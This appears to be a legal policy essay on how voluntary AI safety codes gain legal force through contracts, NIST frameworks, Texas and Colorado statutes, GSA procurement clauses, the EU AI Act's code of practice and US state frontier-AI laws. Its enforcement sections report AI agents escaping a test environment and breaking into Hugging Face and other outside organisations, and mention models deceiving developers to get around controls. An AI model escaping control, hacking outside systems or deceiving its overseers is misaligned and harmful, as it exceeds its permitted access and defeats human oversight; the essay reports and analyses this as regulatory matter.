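A reference can be fixed to one dated version of a code or move with the code as its authors amend it. Suppose a bank buys a model from a developer, and an industry group has published a code that requires outside testing before each release. The bank's lawyers could write either of these clauses:

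- Fixed: "The Supplier shall comply with the Model Safety Code, version 1.0, dated 1 March 2026."
- Moving: "The Supplier shall comply with the Model Safety Code as amended from time to time."

A year later the industry group issues version 2.0, which drops outside testing. Under the fixed clause, the developer still has to arrange the tests. Under the moving clause, the duty disappears, although the bank never agreed to the change and may not have noticed it. If the developer sits on the committee that amends the code, it has helped to rewrite its own contract. But if version 2.0 also adds a precaution against a newly discovered risk, the fixed clause doesn't require the developer to take it.

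Drafters can combine the two, for example by adopting the code "as amended" but keeping the testing required by version 1.0 as a minimum. Another compromise is to pick the version by date. For years the US Defense Department's standard cybersecurity clause held contractors to whichever revision of Special Publication 800-171, a security standard from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was in force when the department invited bids. In May 2024, just before NIST published a third revision, the department told its contracting officers to stay with the second, so the third would not automatically apply to new contracts.

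### The NIST Cybersecurity Framework

The best American precedent for AI codes is also NIST's work, a cybersecurity framework whose history Liu traces in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026). In 2013, after a run of large data breaches and with no suitable legislation in place, President Obama directed NIST by executive order to write a framework for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. NIST published it in 2014 as a voluntary framework that gave companies a common vocabulary and a flexible way to manage risk under five headings (identify, protect, detect, respond, recover). Later that year, Congress confirmed NIST's role in a statute that kept the framework voluntary.

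The framework first gained force inside the government, through an audit form. Inspectors general already had to audit federal agencies' security programmes every year. In 2016 the White House budget office (OMB) and the Department of Homeland Security rearranged the audit questions under the framework's five headings. No law or executive order required this. But an agency that wanted a good audit now had to describe its work in the framework's terms, and Liu points out that it could do so with its existing staff and budget.

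In 2017, about three years after NIST published its voluntary Cybersecurity Framework, President Trump's Executive Order 13800 required federal agencies to use it. The order names the framework "or any successor document", so the requirement also covers later versions. Agencies had 90 days to report how they were putting the framework into practice, and a poor report could lead the Office of Management and Budget to question or cut an agency's technology budget.

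Liu writes that the framework then spread to the private sector through government contracts. This is plausible, but the path is less direct than it sounds. The Defense Department's clause, for instance, cites Special Publication 800-171, not the framework. Companies also had other reasons to adopt the framework, which was free and well regarded, so it is hard to know how much private adoption came from federal pressure.

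Ohio passed a cybersecurity safe harbour in 2018, and other states, including Iowa, Connecticut and Utah, followed. Under Ohio's law, a company sued over a data breach has a defence to claims that it lacked reasonable security if its programme reasonably conformed to the NIST framework or another listed standard. Connecticut's version protects companies only from punitive damages. Ohio's law also handles revisions sensibly, giving companies a year to catch up when NIST updates the framework. NIST published version 2.0 in February 2024, so an Ohio company still relying on the old version in March 2025 had probably lost its defence.

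After more than a decade, however, the framework is mandatory mainly for the government itself and remains voluntary for most private companies. That includes critical infrastructure as a whole, for which Obama commissioned it, although separate rules bind some sectors.

Liu's explanation is that the executive branch can give orders to agencies and set terms for contractors. It had no such power over the companies covered by Obama's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary principles from 2012. Making those principles enforceable required a statute. When the administration drafted one in 2015, industry called it excessive, privacy groups said it was full of loopholes, and nobody in Congress would sponsor it. Liu thinks AI is more like cybersecurity, because the government is a large customer of AI companies. That seems right for the products the government buys, but its purchasing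 gives it little influence over a model that a developer uses only internally, or over a developer that can do without federal business.

### State laws that give credit for following NIST's AI framework

NIST published a similar voluntary guide for AI, the AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023, and added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. Texas and Colorado wrote NIST's AI guidance into statutes, but only the Texas law still gives credit for following it.

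The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), in force since January 2026, bans a short list of practices, such as developing an AI system intended to encourage suicide or crime. A company has 60 days after notice from the attorney general to fix a violation. If it doesn't, penalties run from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, with up to $40,000 a day for one that continues. One defence mentions substantial compliance with the "most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile, or with another recognised framework, so the version of the profile that the Act refers to changes whenever NIST updates it.

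The act is poorly drafted. It protects a defendant that discovers a violation "through" any of several routes, but the last one lumps together compliance with NIST's framework and "an internal review process". Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* treats compliance as a defence by itself. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* describes a narrower defence, for companies that both comply and find their own violations. The narrower reading fits the grammar better, since the words about internal review make sense only as another way of discovering a violation. It also matches Colorado's 2024 act, whose defence required a company both to find and fix the problem and to be following a recognised framework. But a Texas court could adopt either reading, and the choice matters a lot because the broader one protects a company that follows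 NIST's framework even if someone else uncovers the violation.

The Texas act's defence for companies that follow NIST's guidance does little for frontier safety. Most of the act's bans on private companies require intent, and a company that deliberately builds a system to encourage suicide is unlikely to follow that guidance. The act also doesn't require developers to test for biological or cyber risks, so they need no defence for failing to do so.

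Colorado's 2024 act covered AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, and required companies using them to take reasonable care against discrimination. A late version of the bill (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) required these companies to run a risk-management programme that was reasonable in light of the "latest version" of NIST's AI framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a company could show reasonable care by keeping a programme consistent with NIST's framework.

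None of this took effect. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, describe sustained opposition from industry, a delayed start date and, in April 2026, a lawsuit by xAI that the federal government moved to join. The state's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement while the court considered xAI's request to block the act. The Colorado General Assembly's official record, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), shows that a replacement bill was introduced on 1 May and signed on 14 May, after passing the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* adds that the legislature had adopted a working group's proposal almost word for word.

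The new Colorado law applies from January 2027 and mainly requires notices, documentation and an opportunity for human review. It drops the duty of care and the risk-management programme. Byte Back (2026) notes that a 60-day period to fix violations replaces the old defence. Without these provisions, following NIST's framework no longer earns a company any credit under the act, even though NIST did not change the framework.

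Texas faces a different risk. In July 2025 the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI framework. If NIST made similar cuts to the generative AI profile, the conditions of the Texas defence would change the same day, without a vote by the state legislature. Removing a safety test from the profile would change the defence in the same way.

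### Selling AI to the federal government

US federal agencies began setting conditions for the AI they buy in earnest in 2025. That July, an executive order required them to include "Unbiased AI Principles", on truthfulness and ideological neutrality, in their contracts for large language models. Vendors that broke the principles could have to pay for the system's removal. The order didn't make an industry code binding, because the government wrote the principles itself, but it showed how quickly the government can add conditions to its contracts.

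The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the federal government, then drafted a standard clause. The March 2026 version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to supply, on request, system documentation "consistent with NIST AI Risk Management Framework guidelines". The draft did not specify a version of the framework, so contractors would have had to guess whether later revisions counted. It also required them to carry out, when asked and as far as possible, any OMB directives on AI issued during the contract. This is an extreme form of moving reference, because the contractor would be agreeing to directives that had not yet been written.

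In June, GSA published a revised draft in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), and it took comments until August. The draft defined four supply-chain roles, including developer and operator, by referring to an appendix in version 1.0 of NIST's framework (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026). This fixed reference was modest because it adopted NIST's categories but not its advice on managing risk.

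The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. The law firm Wiley reports in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that GSA deleted the four role definitions. The clause still identifies subcontractors by tasks such as "AI design" and "AI deployment", which are headings from NIST's appendix. It also cites Revision 5 of a NIST security catalogue to help define open-source components.

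The parts of the clause that matter more for frontier safety are unrelated to NIST. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, a contractor must tell the government within seven days of a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails. A developer that relaxed its safeguards without telling the government could therefore breach its contract, even if its own published framework allowed the change.

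But a government that is a large enough customer can also use a contract to override part of a voluntary code. The March draft prohibited a system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", though it didn't require retraining. Those policies arguably include a developer's voluntary usage rules. Letson and colleagues found the same prohibition in the June draft. According to Wiley's summary, the final clause overrides conflicting contractor policies and terms of service.

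GSA can also easily undo the clause. It issued the clause as a class deviation, a standing departure from its normal purchasing rules for a category of contracts. Will explains that the deviation remains policy until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking, which has no set date.

### Sardines and the World Trade Organization

Treaties can adopt codes too, as CETA does by naming the IBA's Conflicts Guidelines. They can also give force to standards they don't name. The usual example is EC–Sardines, a WTO dispute about canned fish.

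A 1989 European regulation allowed only one species, the European pilchard, to be sold as preserved "sardines". Peru wanted to sell a related Pacific species. The Codex Alimentarius, a collection of voluntary international food standards, allowed sellers to call such fish sardines with a qualifier, such as the country of origin. Europe had never promised to follow that standard, but it had joined the World Trade Organization, whose Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate.

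Peru complained in 2001, and the following year the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in its favour in *EC–Sardines*. The judges held that Peru had to show that the Codex standard would protect consumers well enough, and found that Peru had. They also rejected Europe's argument that the standard counted only if Codex had adopted it by consensus. In 2003 Europe changed its rules so that sellers could call other species "sardines" if they added the fish's scientific name.

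Years after the parties agreed to the treaty, a government therefore had to follow a voluntary standard or justify ignoring it. An international AI standard could in principle gain force in the same way, but it would have to come from a recognised standard-setting body, which a group of companies signing a pledge is not. The agreement also covers goods, so it is doubtful whether it applies to a model that customers use over the internet.

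### Old text

A reference to a fixed edition of a code goes out of date when the code is revised. American federal regulations are especially prone to this, because an agency can incorporate only the edition it has approved, and later revisions don't count until it amends its regulation. The US workplace safety regulator adopted a large batch of industry standards in 1971, and some of its rules went on citing editions from the 1960s for decades. Its inspectors therefore don't penalise an employer that breaks the old text while following a newer standard that protects workers at least as well.

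That remedy depends on a tolerant regulator, and AI changes much faster than ladders and wiring. NIST wrote its generative AI profile before companies commonly let AI agents work alone for hours. A statute tied to that edition would already miss much of what now worries safety researchers. Ohio's grace period looks like the best available fix, as long as the body revising the code is trustworthy.

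### Lawmaking by private bodies

Moving references give whoever edits the code some control over the law, and American courts have limited this since the 1930s. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let the larger coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set working hours for the whole industry. The judges objected that Congress had given some companies power over their competitors. A statute that required all AI developers to follow whatever code six of them had most recently agreed on could be challenged on the same grounds.

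Courts allow private bodies to help when a public authority keeps the final say. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company calculates what carriers owe, because the company works under the communications regulator. States set their own limits on delegating power to private bodies. The Texas Supreme Court applied a strict version in 1997, when it struck down the powers of a private foundation that taxed cotton growers to fight weevils. State courts generally accept a law that adopts a specific version of a private code more readily than one that also adopts future changes, because the legislature could read the specific version before adopting it.

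The doctrine is less of a threat to existing references, because NIST is a public agency and following a safe harbour is voluntary. The same reasoning makes procurement attractive to those who want private standards to count for more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments recognise effective private standards in guidance or purchasing requirements, neither of which needs a statute that binds the whole industry.

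### Standards behind a paywall

For decades, EU legislation has set general requirements, and the European Commission has asked private standards bodies to work out the details. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the resulting "harmonised standard" in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow the standard are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The AI Act's treatment of codes comes from the same tradition. The standards bodies fund themselves partly by selling the texts, which raises the question of whether people should have to pay to read standards that have legal effect.

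In *James Elliott Construction v. Irish Asphalt* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard written by a private body formed part of EU law. An Irish builder had bought crushed stone for a youth centre in Dublin, and sued the supplier after pyrite in the stone swelled and cracked the building. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU court what the standard meant. The EU court held that it could answer because the Commission had commissioned and supervised the standard, and publication in the Official Journal gave it legal effects. It also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind the Irish court when it decided whether the stone was of good enough quality under ordinary sales law.

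That ruling made the paywall hard to defend. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal, reasoning that citizens must be able to read rules that are part of EU law. The court did not abolish copyright in the standards, so its decision gives people a right to ask for access but leaves open how the standards bodies will pay for their work. In the United States, a federal appeals court ruled similarly in 2023 that fair use allowed Public.Resource.Org to post standards that regulations had incorporated.

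The frontier AI codes and NIST's documents are free online, but the International Organization for Standardization sells standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which Colorado's 2024 act named. A small company in Colorado would have had to pay to read one of the standards for judging its own compliance.

### Wording too vague to enforce

In *Shamil Bank of Bahrain v. Beximco* (2004), the English Court of Appeal held that parties can incorporate outside rules into a contract only if they identify specific provisions. A bank had lent money under agreements governed by English law, "subject to the principles of the Glorious Sharia'a". The borrowers argued that the loans were unenforceable because they charged disguised interest, which Islamic law forbids. The court made them pay because the agreements referred only generally to a body of principles on which scholars disagree.

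Many AI codes would do badly under that test. If a contract required a developer to act "in accordance with the Seoul commitments", a judge could check whether the developer had set thresholds, but could not check compliance with the many passages about what is appropriate. NIST's AI framework has a similar problem because it lists outcomes and lets each organisation choose among them, so almost any careful-looking documentation is "consistent" with it. Vague codes also create a constitutional problem in statutes with penalties, because American courts can refuse to enforce a law that gives people no fair warning of what it forbids.

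GSA's clause suggests how a powerful customer can enforce a vague standard without going to court. The clause requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models respond factually, which a court could enforce but would probably interpret leniently. Will reports, however, that the government reserved the right to run its own tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and to suspend use of a model at any time. An earlier draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem.

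## The EU code of practice and the statute behind it

The EU's AI Act gives the GPAI code its legal effect without incorporating it. The Act imposes broad duties on every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU and lets companies use a code of practice as evidence that they have met those duties. The code's legal weight therefore depends on the exact wording of a few provisions, one of which legislators rewrote in July 2026.

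### What the Act requires

Article 53 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets duties for every "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning a company that develops the model and puts it on the market. Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build products on the model, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models are among the most advanced.

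Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. Under the 2024 text, a model is presumed to be in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, partly by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and mitigate the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the models and their hardware with adequate cybersecurity.

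These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission could enforce them a year later for new models, but has to wait until August 2027 for models that were already on sale. The duties are worded very generally. Article 55 does not specify how many days a company has to report an incident, whereas the code sets a limit of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

### Three ways to show compliance

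Article 55(2), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2*, gives providers three ways to show that they meet these duties, and Article 53(4) does the same for the duties in Article 53. A provider "may rely on codes of practice" until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to conform, as far as the standard covers the duty. A provider that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

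Under a presumption of conformity, the Commission has to prove that a provider that followed the standard still broke the Act. A code gives the provider less protection, because the Commission accepts it in principle as evidence of compliance but can still decide that the evidence falls short. The Commission would look bad if it found that a company had broken the law despite faithfully following the code, but Article 55 doesn't prevent such a finding.

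Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and denies that they give a presumption of conformity. The recital is part of the regulation's explanatory preamble. Signatories still get an easier way to prove their case, which is a weak form of favourable treatment. People often confuse this with a presumption of conformity. A wiki article titled *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, for example, says that EU regulators assume a provider that follows the code meets the legal requirements.

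### The power that legislators removed

Until July 2026, Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it "a general validity within the Union", according to the older text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Act never defined general validity. It could have meant only that every member state had to accept the code as evidence, or that the code applied even to companies that hadn't signed it. The second reading fits badly with the right to use alternative means. But approval would have been an implementing act, a binding measure that the Commission adopts under the supervision of member states, which would have given the code a firmer status than it has now.

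Legislators used the Omnibus to remove this power, the most direct way of turning the code into a general rule, on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began. Under the new paragraph, the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, after hearing a board of member state representatives, and publishes its assessment. According to Recital 41, codes with so little legal effect don't strictly need an implementing act.

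Article 55(2) still mentions an "approved code of practice", although nobody can now approve one. Under Recital 41, providers should instead be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate", but the recital cites Article 54(2), which deals with companies' authorised representatives. The drafters presumably meant Article 55(2). A non-signatory could try to argue that it therefore has no approved code to depart from, but it would still have to meet the statutory duties.

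The Commission keeps another power under paragraph 9, which *Article 56* reproduces. It may adopt binding "common rules" if a code is late or the AI Office finds it inadequate. Oddly, the Commission can replace an inadequate code with binding rules but can't make an adequate one binding. It is also uncertain whether the Commission could still use this power if it changed its mind about the GPAI code, since the paragraph was mainly a backstop for the August 2025 deadline.

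Under Article 93, a company whose model worries the Commission can offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make them binding. If the commitments include particular measures from the code, those measures then become legal duties for that company alone.

### Fines

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, refuses access to a model or ignores an order to take corrective measures. Half-true answers to a request for information carry the same maximum fine, as TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) warned.

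Departing from a code is not one of the listed grounds for a fine. But when the Commission sets the amount of a fine, it must consider any commitments the provider made in a code. In 2025 the Commission described such commitments as a possible reason to reduce a fine. They might also count against a signatory that knowingly skipped a measure, because signing would show that the company knew what precaution was expected.

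### Drafting and dilution

Negotiators added codes of practice for general-purpose AI models to the AI Act in closed talks at the end of 2023. Neither the Council's version of the Act nor the Parliament's had provided for them. France, Germany and Italy had by then argued for self-regulation, so the idea came partly from governments that did not want detailed statutory rules.

The thirteen experts who wrote the GPAI code ran four working groups from September 2024. They published three drafts, and Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes three rounds of feedback and hundreds of participants. The experts delivered the final text on 10 July 2025, after the Act's deadline of 2 May. By then, businesses were pressing the Commission to postpone enforcement, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

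Some parts of the text became weaker during drafting. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research among the systemic risks that every signatory would have to assess. By the third draft neither was on the compulsory list, and discrimination had become a risk to consider. Under the final code, signatories must always assess four risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation) and look for others themselves. Civil society groups complained that model providers had their own workshops with the drafters.

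The effect of the lobbying is harder to judge. The rules on outside evaluation and incident reporting survived, though they are among the more expensive to follow. A shorter list of risks may be easier to enforce, but dropping automated research from the list looks like a mistake now that AI does a growing share of the leading developers' own research.

### What the code contains

The code has twelve commitments in three chapters. The transparency chapter's single commitment mainly requires signatories to fill in a standard documentation form for each model. The copyright chapter also has one commitment, which includes promises not to bypass paywalls when collecting data and to obey websites' machine-readable instructions not to crawl them.

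The other ten commitments are in the chapter on safety and security, which applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a safety framework and uses it to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it has to reduce them before going ahead. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report that explains this decision and describes the model's tests and safeguards. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Companies made some of these promises in Seoul but reported on them mainly to the public. Under the code, they send the full documents to a regulator, and the public may see only summaries.

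On 1 August 2025 the Commission issued its opinion that the code "adequately covers" Articles 53 and 55. CADE Project's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the Commission accepted the lack of formal performance indicators because signatories have to report on their work. The AI Office is to coordinate an update of the code at least every two years.

### Who signed

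At the start of August 2025, the Commission published a list of about two dozen full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others were small European firms that do not train frontier models. Google signed while warning that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. This is a little surprising, given how noncommittal its own framework was. For transparency and copyright it has to show compliance in another way, like any non-signatory.

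Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some basis, since the Act doesn't require providers to use outside evaluators or to report a cybersecurity breach within five days. But any text that defines "adequate" in measurable terms will contain details that the Act lacks. The big Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, were also missing from the list of signatories.

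### One request, two companies

Suppose two developers release models of similar ability, and only one has signed the code. The AI Office asks each developer how it tested, before release, whether its model could help with biological weapons, and who outside the company took part in the testing.

The signatory hired an independent laboratory and sends the laboratory's findings with its own framework and the model report. It has to prove that it did what the code calls for, which is mostly a question of fact. It doesn't have to argue that this kind of testing is enough for Article 55, because the Commission's opinion has already addressed that in general terms.

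For its tests, the non-signatory used forty of its own scientists, who work separately from the product team. It has to prove that it ran the tests, but first it has to persuade the Commission that internal testing can satisfy Article 55. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which a non-signatory compares its own measures with those in the code. So the company has to defend each departure from a code it declined to sign. It may succeed, especially if its scientists found problems that outsiders usually miss. The guidelines also warn that non-signatories may get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work.

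Suppose the signatory cancelled the outside tests to meet a launch date. It can no longer rely on the code to show compliance on this point, but it hasn't automatically broken the law. Like the non-signatory, it can argue that its internal tests were good enough, although it will have to explain why it had promised outside tests. The Commission could fine either company only if it found that the company had infringed Article 55 itself.

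### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office expected providers to have their documentation ready and either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so the account is first-hand but comes from the providers' side.

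Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It did not send safety questions to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some. It sent questions about copyright to over thirty companies. Virkkunen said the Commission had picked developers that had not published the training-data summary or had ignored informal requests, so cooperation seems to have mattered more than signing the code. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

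Two incidents in the summer posed a harder test. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations during testing. The Commission demanded information from both companies, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In November it sent further questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

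The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escaped from testing as one the company had put into service. A Commission official replied that the office won't police testing as such, but that the Act applies once an escaped model affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes both from a Euronews report.

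The exemption favours Scannell on its face. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's "development" as well as its use, which would be strange if development were entirely outside the Act's scope. The companies' position is even weaker if one of the models was already on sale when it escaped. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, identified one of OpenAI's two models as its flagship, Sol.

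Timing is another obstacle to a fine. OpenAI disclosed its breach in July, but Article 101 applied only from 2 August. EU law does not allow penalties for conduct that carried none at the time, so a fine would probably have to be for failures that continued after that date.

The Commission appears willing to try. It is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Officially, as of 6 December, the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. It has not yet found that any company broke the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

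The AI Office's capacity may limit enforcement more than the law does. Stan reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. OpenAI or Anthropic can easily put more people than that on a single model. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources", but adds that this does not affect the budgetary procedure, so it guarantees no money. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the means to check claims about computing power and test results. Without such checks, the AI Office could treat a signatory with a neat model report more leniently than a non-signatory that gives an honest but messy account.

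### Is the code already binding?

Some facts support the view that the code already binds companies in practice. The AI Office apparently measures non-signatories against the code's three chapters, and the Commission suggests that these companies use the code for their gap analysis. Just before enforcement began, OpenAI publicly explained how its safety work matches the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). In October the Commission's publisher released *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026), a study of the code's eighth commitment, which covers who inside a company is responsible for which risks. The study interprets the commitment by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, as lawyers interpret statutes, and turns it into a checklist.

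None of this is conclusive. Lawyers read contracts just as closely, and a study with recommendations binds nobody. OpenAI signed the code, so it had good reason to say publicly that it was complying. According to Mätzler, non-signatories also have another way to comply.

Formally, the case that only the Act binds is stronger. Legislators could have raised the code's status in 2026 but lowered it. Article 101 sets no fine for breaking a commitment, and Meta's refusal to sign was not an offence. There is also a gap between the code and the Act, as the Hugging Face case shows. In the code, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted that they should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. If the courts decide that the Act does not cover testing, the AI Office will have no way to enforce that promise.

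Still, the Act's duties are too general to apply without more detail, and the code is the only detailed version that the Commission has endorsed. A judge deciding what "adequate" cybersecurity means will want to see the code, even though it lacks the status that the EU's Court of Justice gave to harmonised standards. For a non-signatory, the code already looks like expected practice. Whether it becomes more than that depends on how officials treat the first well-argued alternative way to comply, perhaps from Meta.

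### Replacement by a standard

A harmonised standard may also replace the code. Providers can rely on the code only until such a standard is published, and following the standard would give them a presumption of conformity, which the code does not. Private standards bodies would write the standard in committees where large companies can afford to send the most people. The standard could therefore be weaker than the code while giving companies more legal protection.

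This is unlikely to happen soon. The standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, are so late that the Omnibus postponed the duties that depend on them to December 2027 and August 2028. Standards for frontier models would be harder to write, because the methods for testing these models change every few months.

The Act is also unclear about how far signatories can still rely on the code once a standard is published. Read literally, the Act would end reliance on the code for every duty in Article 55 even if the standard covered only cybersecurity, and signatories would have to find other evidence for their evaluations and incident reports. The more sensible reading is that a standard displaces the code only where it covers the same duty. A recital reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's page on the Act gives this reading some support, because it makes the presumption depend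 on the AI Office finding the standard suitable to cover the relevant obligations.

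## American accords and state laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that require each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, whereas the EU's AI Act points developers to a code that outside experts wrote. In each of the three states, the attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own rules. The federal government has asked developers to do some of what these state laws require, but so far hasn't made it mandatory.

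### One template in three states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the template for the other state laws. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill in June 2025, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027, repeats most of SB 53's wording. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also repeats most of it.

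All three laws apply to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only large developers need a framework. Smaller ones must still publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. But the main penalty clauses cover only large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report faces no fine under them.

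Outsiders can't easily tell how many companies these laws cover. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of state bills and international codes, cites May 2026 estimates that put only three models above the computing threshold, all from xAI and OpenAI. That count is probably too low, because the laws include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, and companies rarely publish how much computing they used.

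The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its precautions, its decisions to release a model, the security of unreleased weights and the risks from models it uses only internally. The laws cover "catastrophic" risks, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model would have to contribute to the incident by helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

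| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
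| Is breaking one's own framework a violation? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |

CSIS gives Illinois a 15-day reporting deadline, but the text that the legislature passed sets 72 hours.

The deadlines for reporting incidents apply to few incidents. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk. The only other qualifying incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in only if the agents had deceived it in that way.

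New York also created a regulator, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will receive the reports, charge large developers for its running costs and write rules to implement the act. Large developers must file a statement naming their main owners and contacts before they can develop or operate a frontier model in New York. Illinois has a similar requirement. In both states the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, a small sum for companies of this size.

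### Promises that became duties

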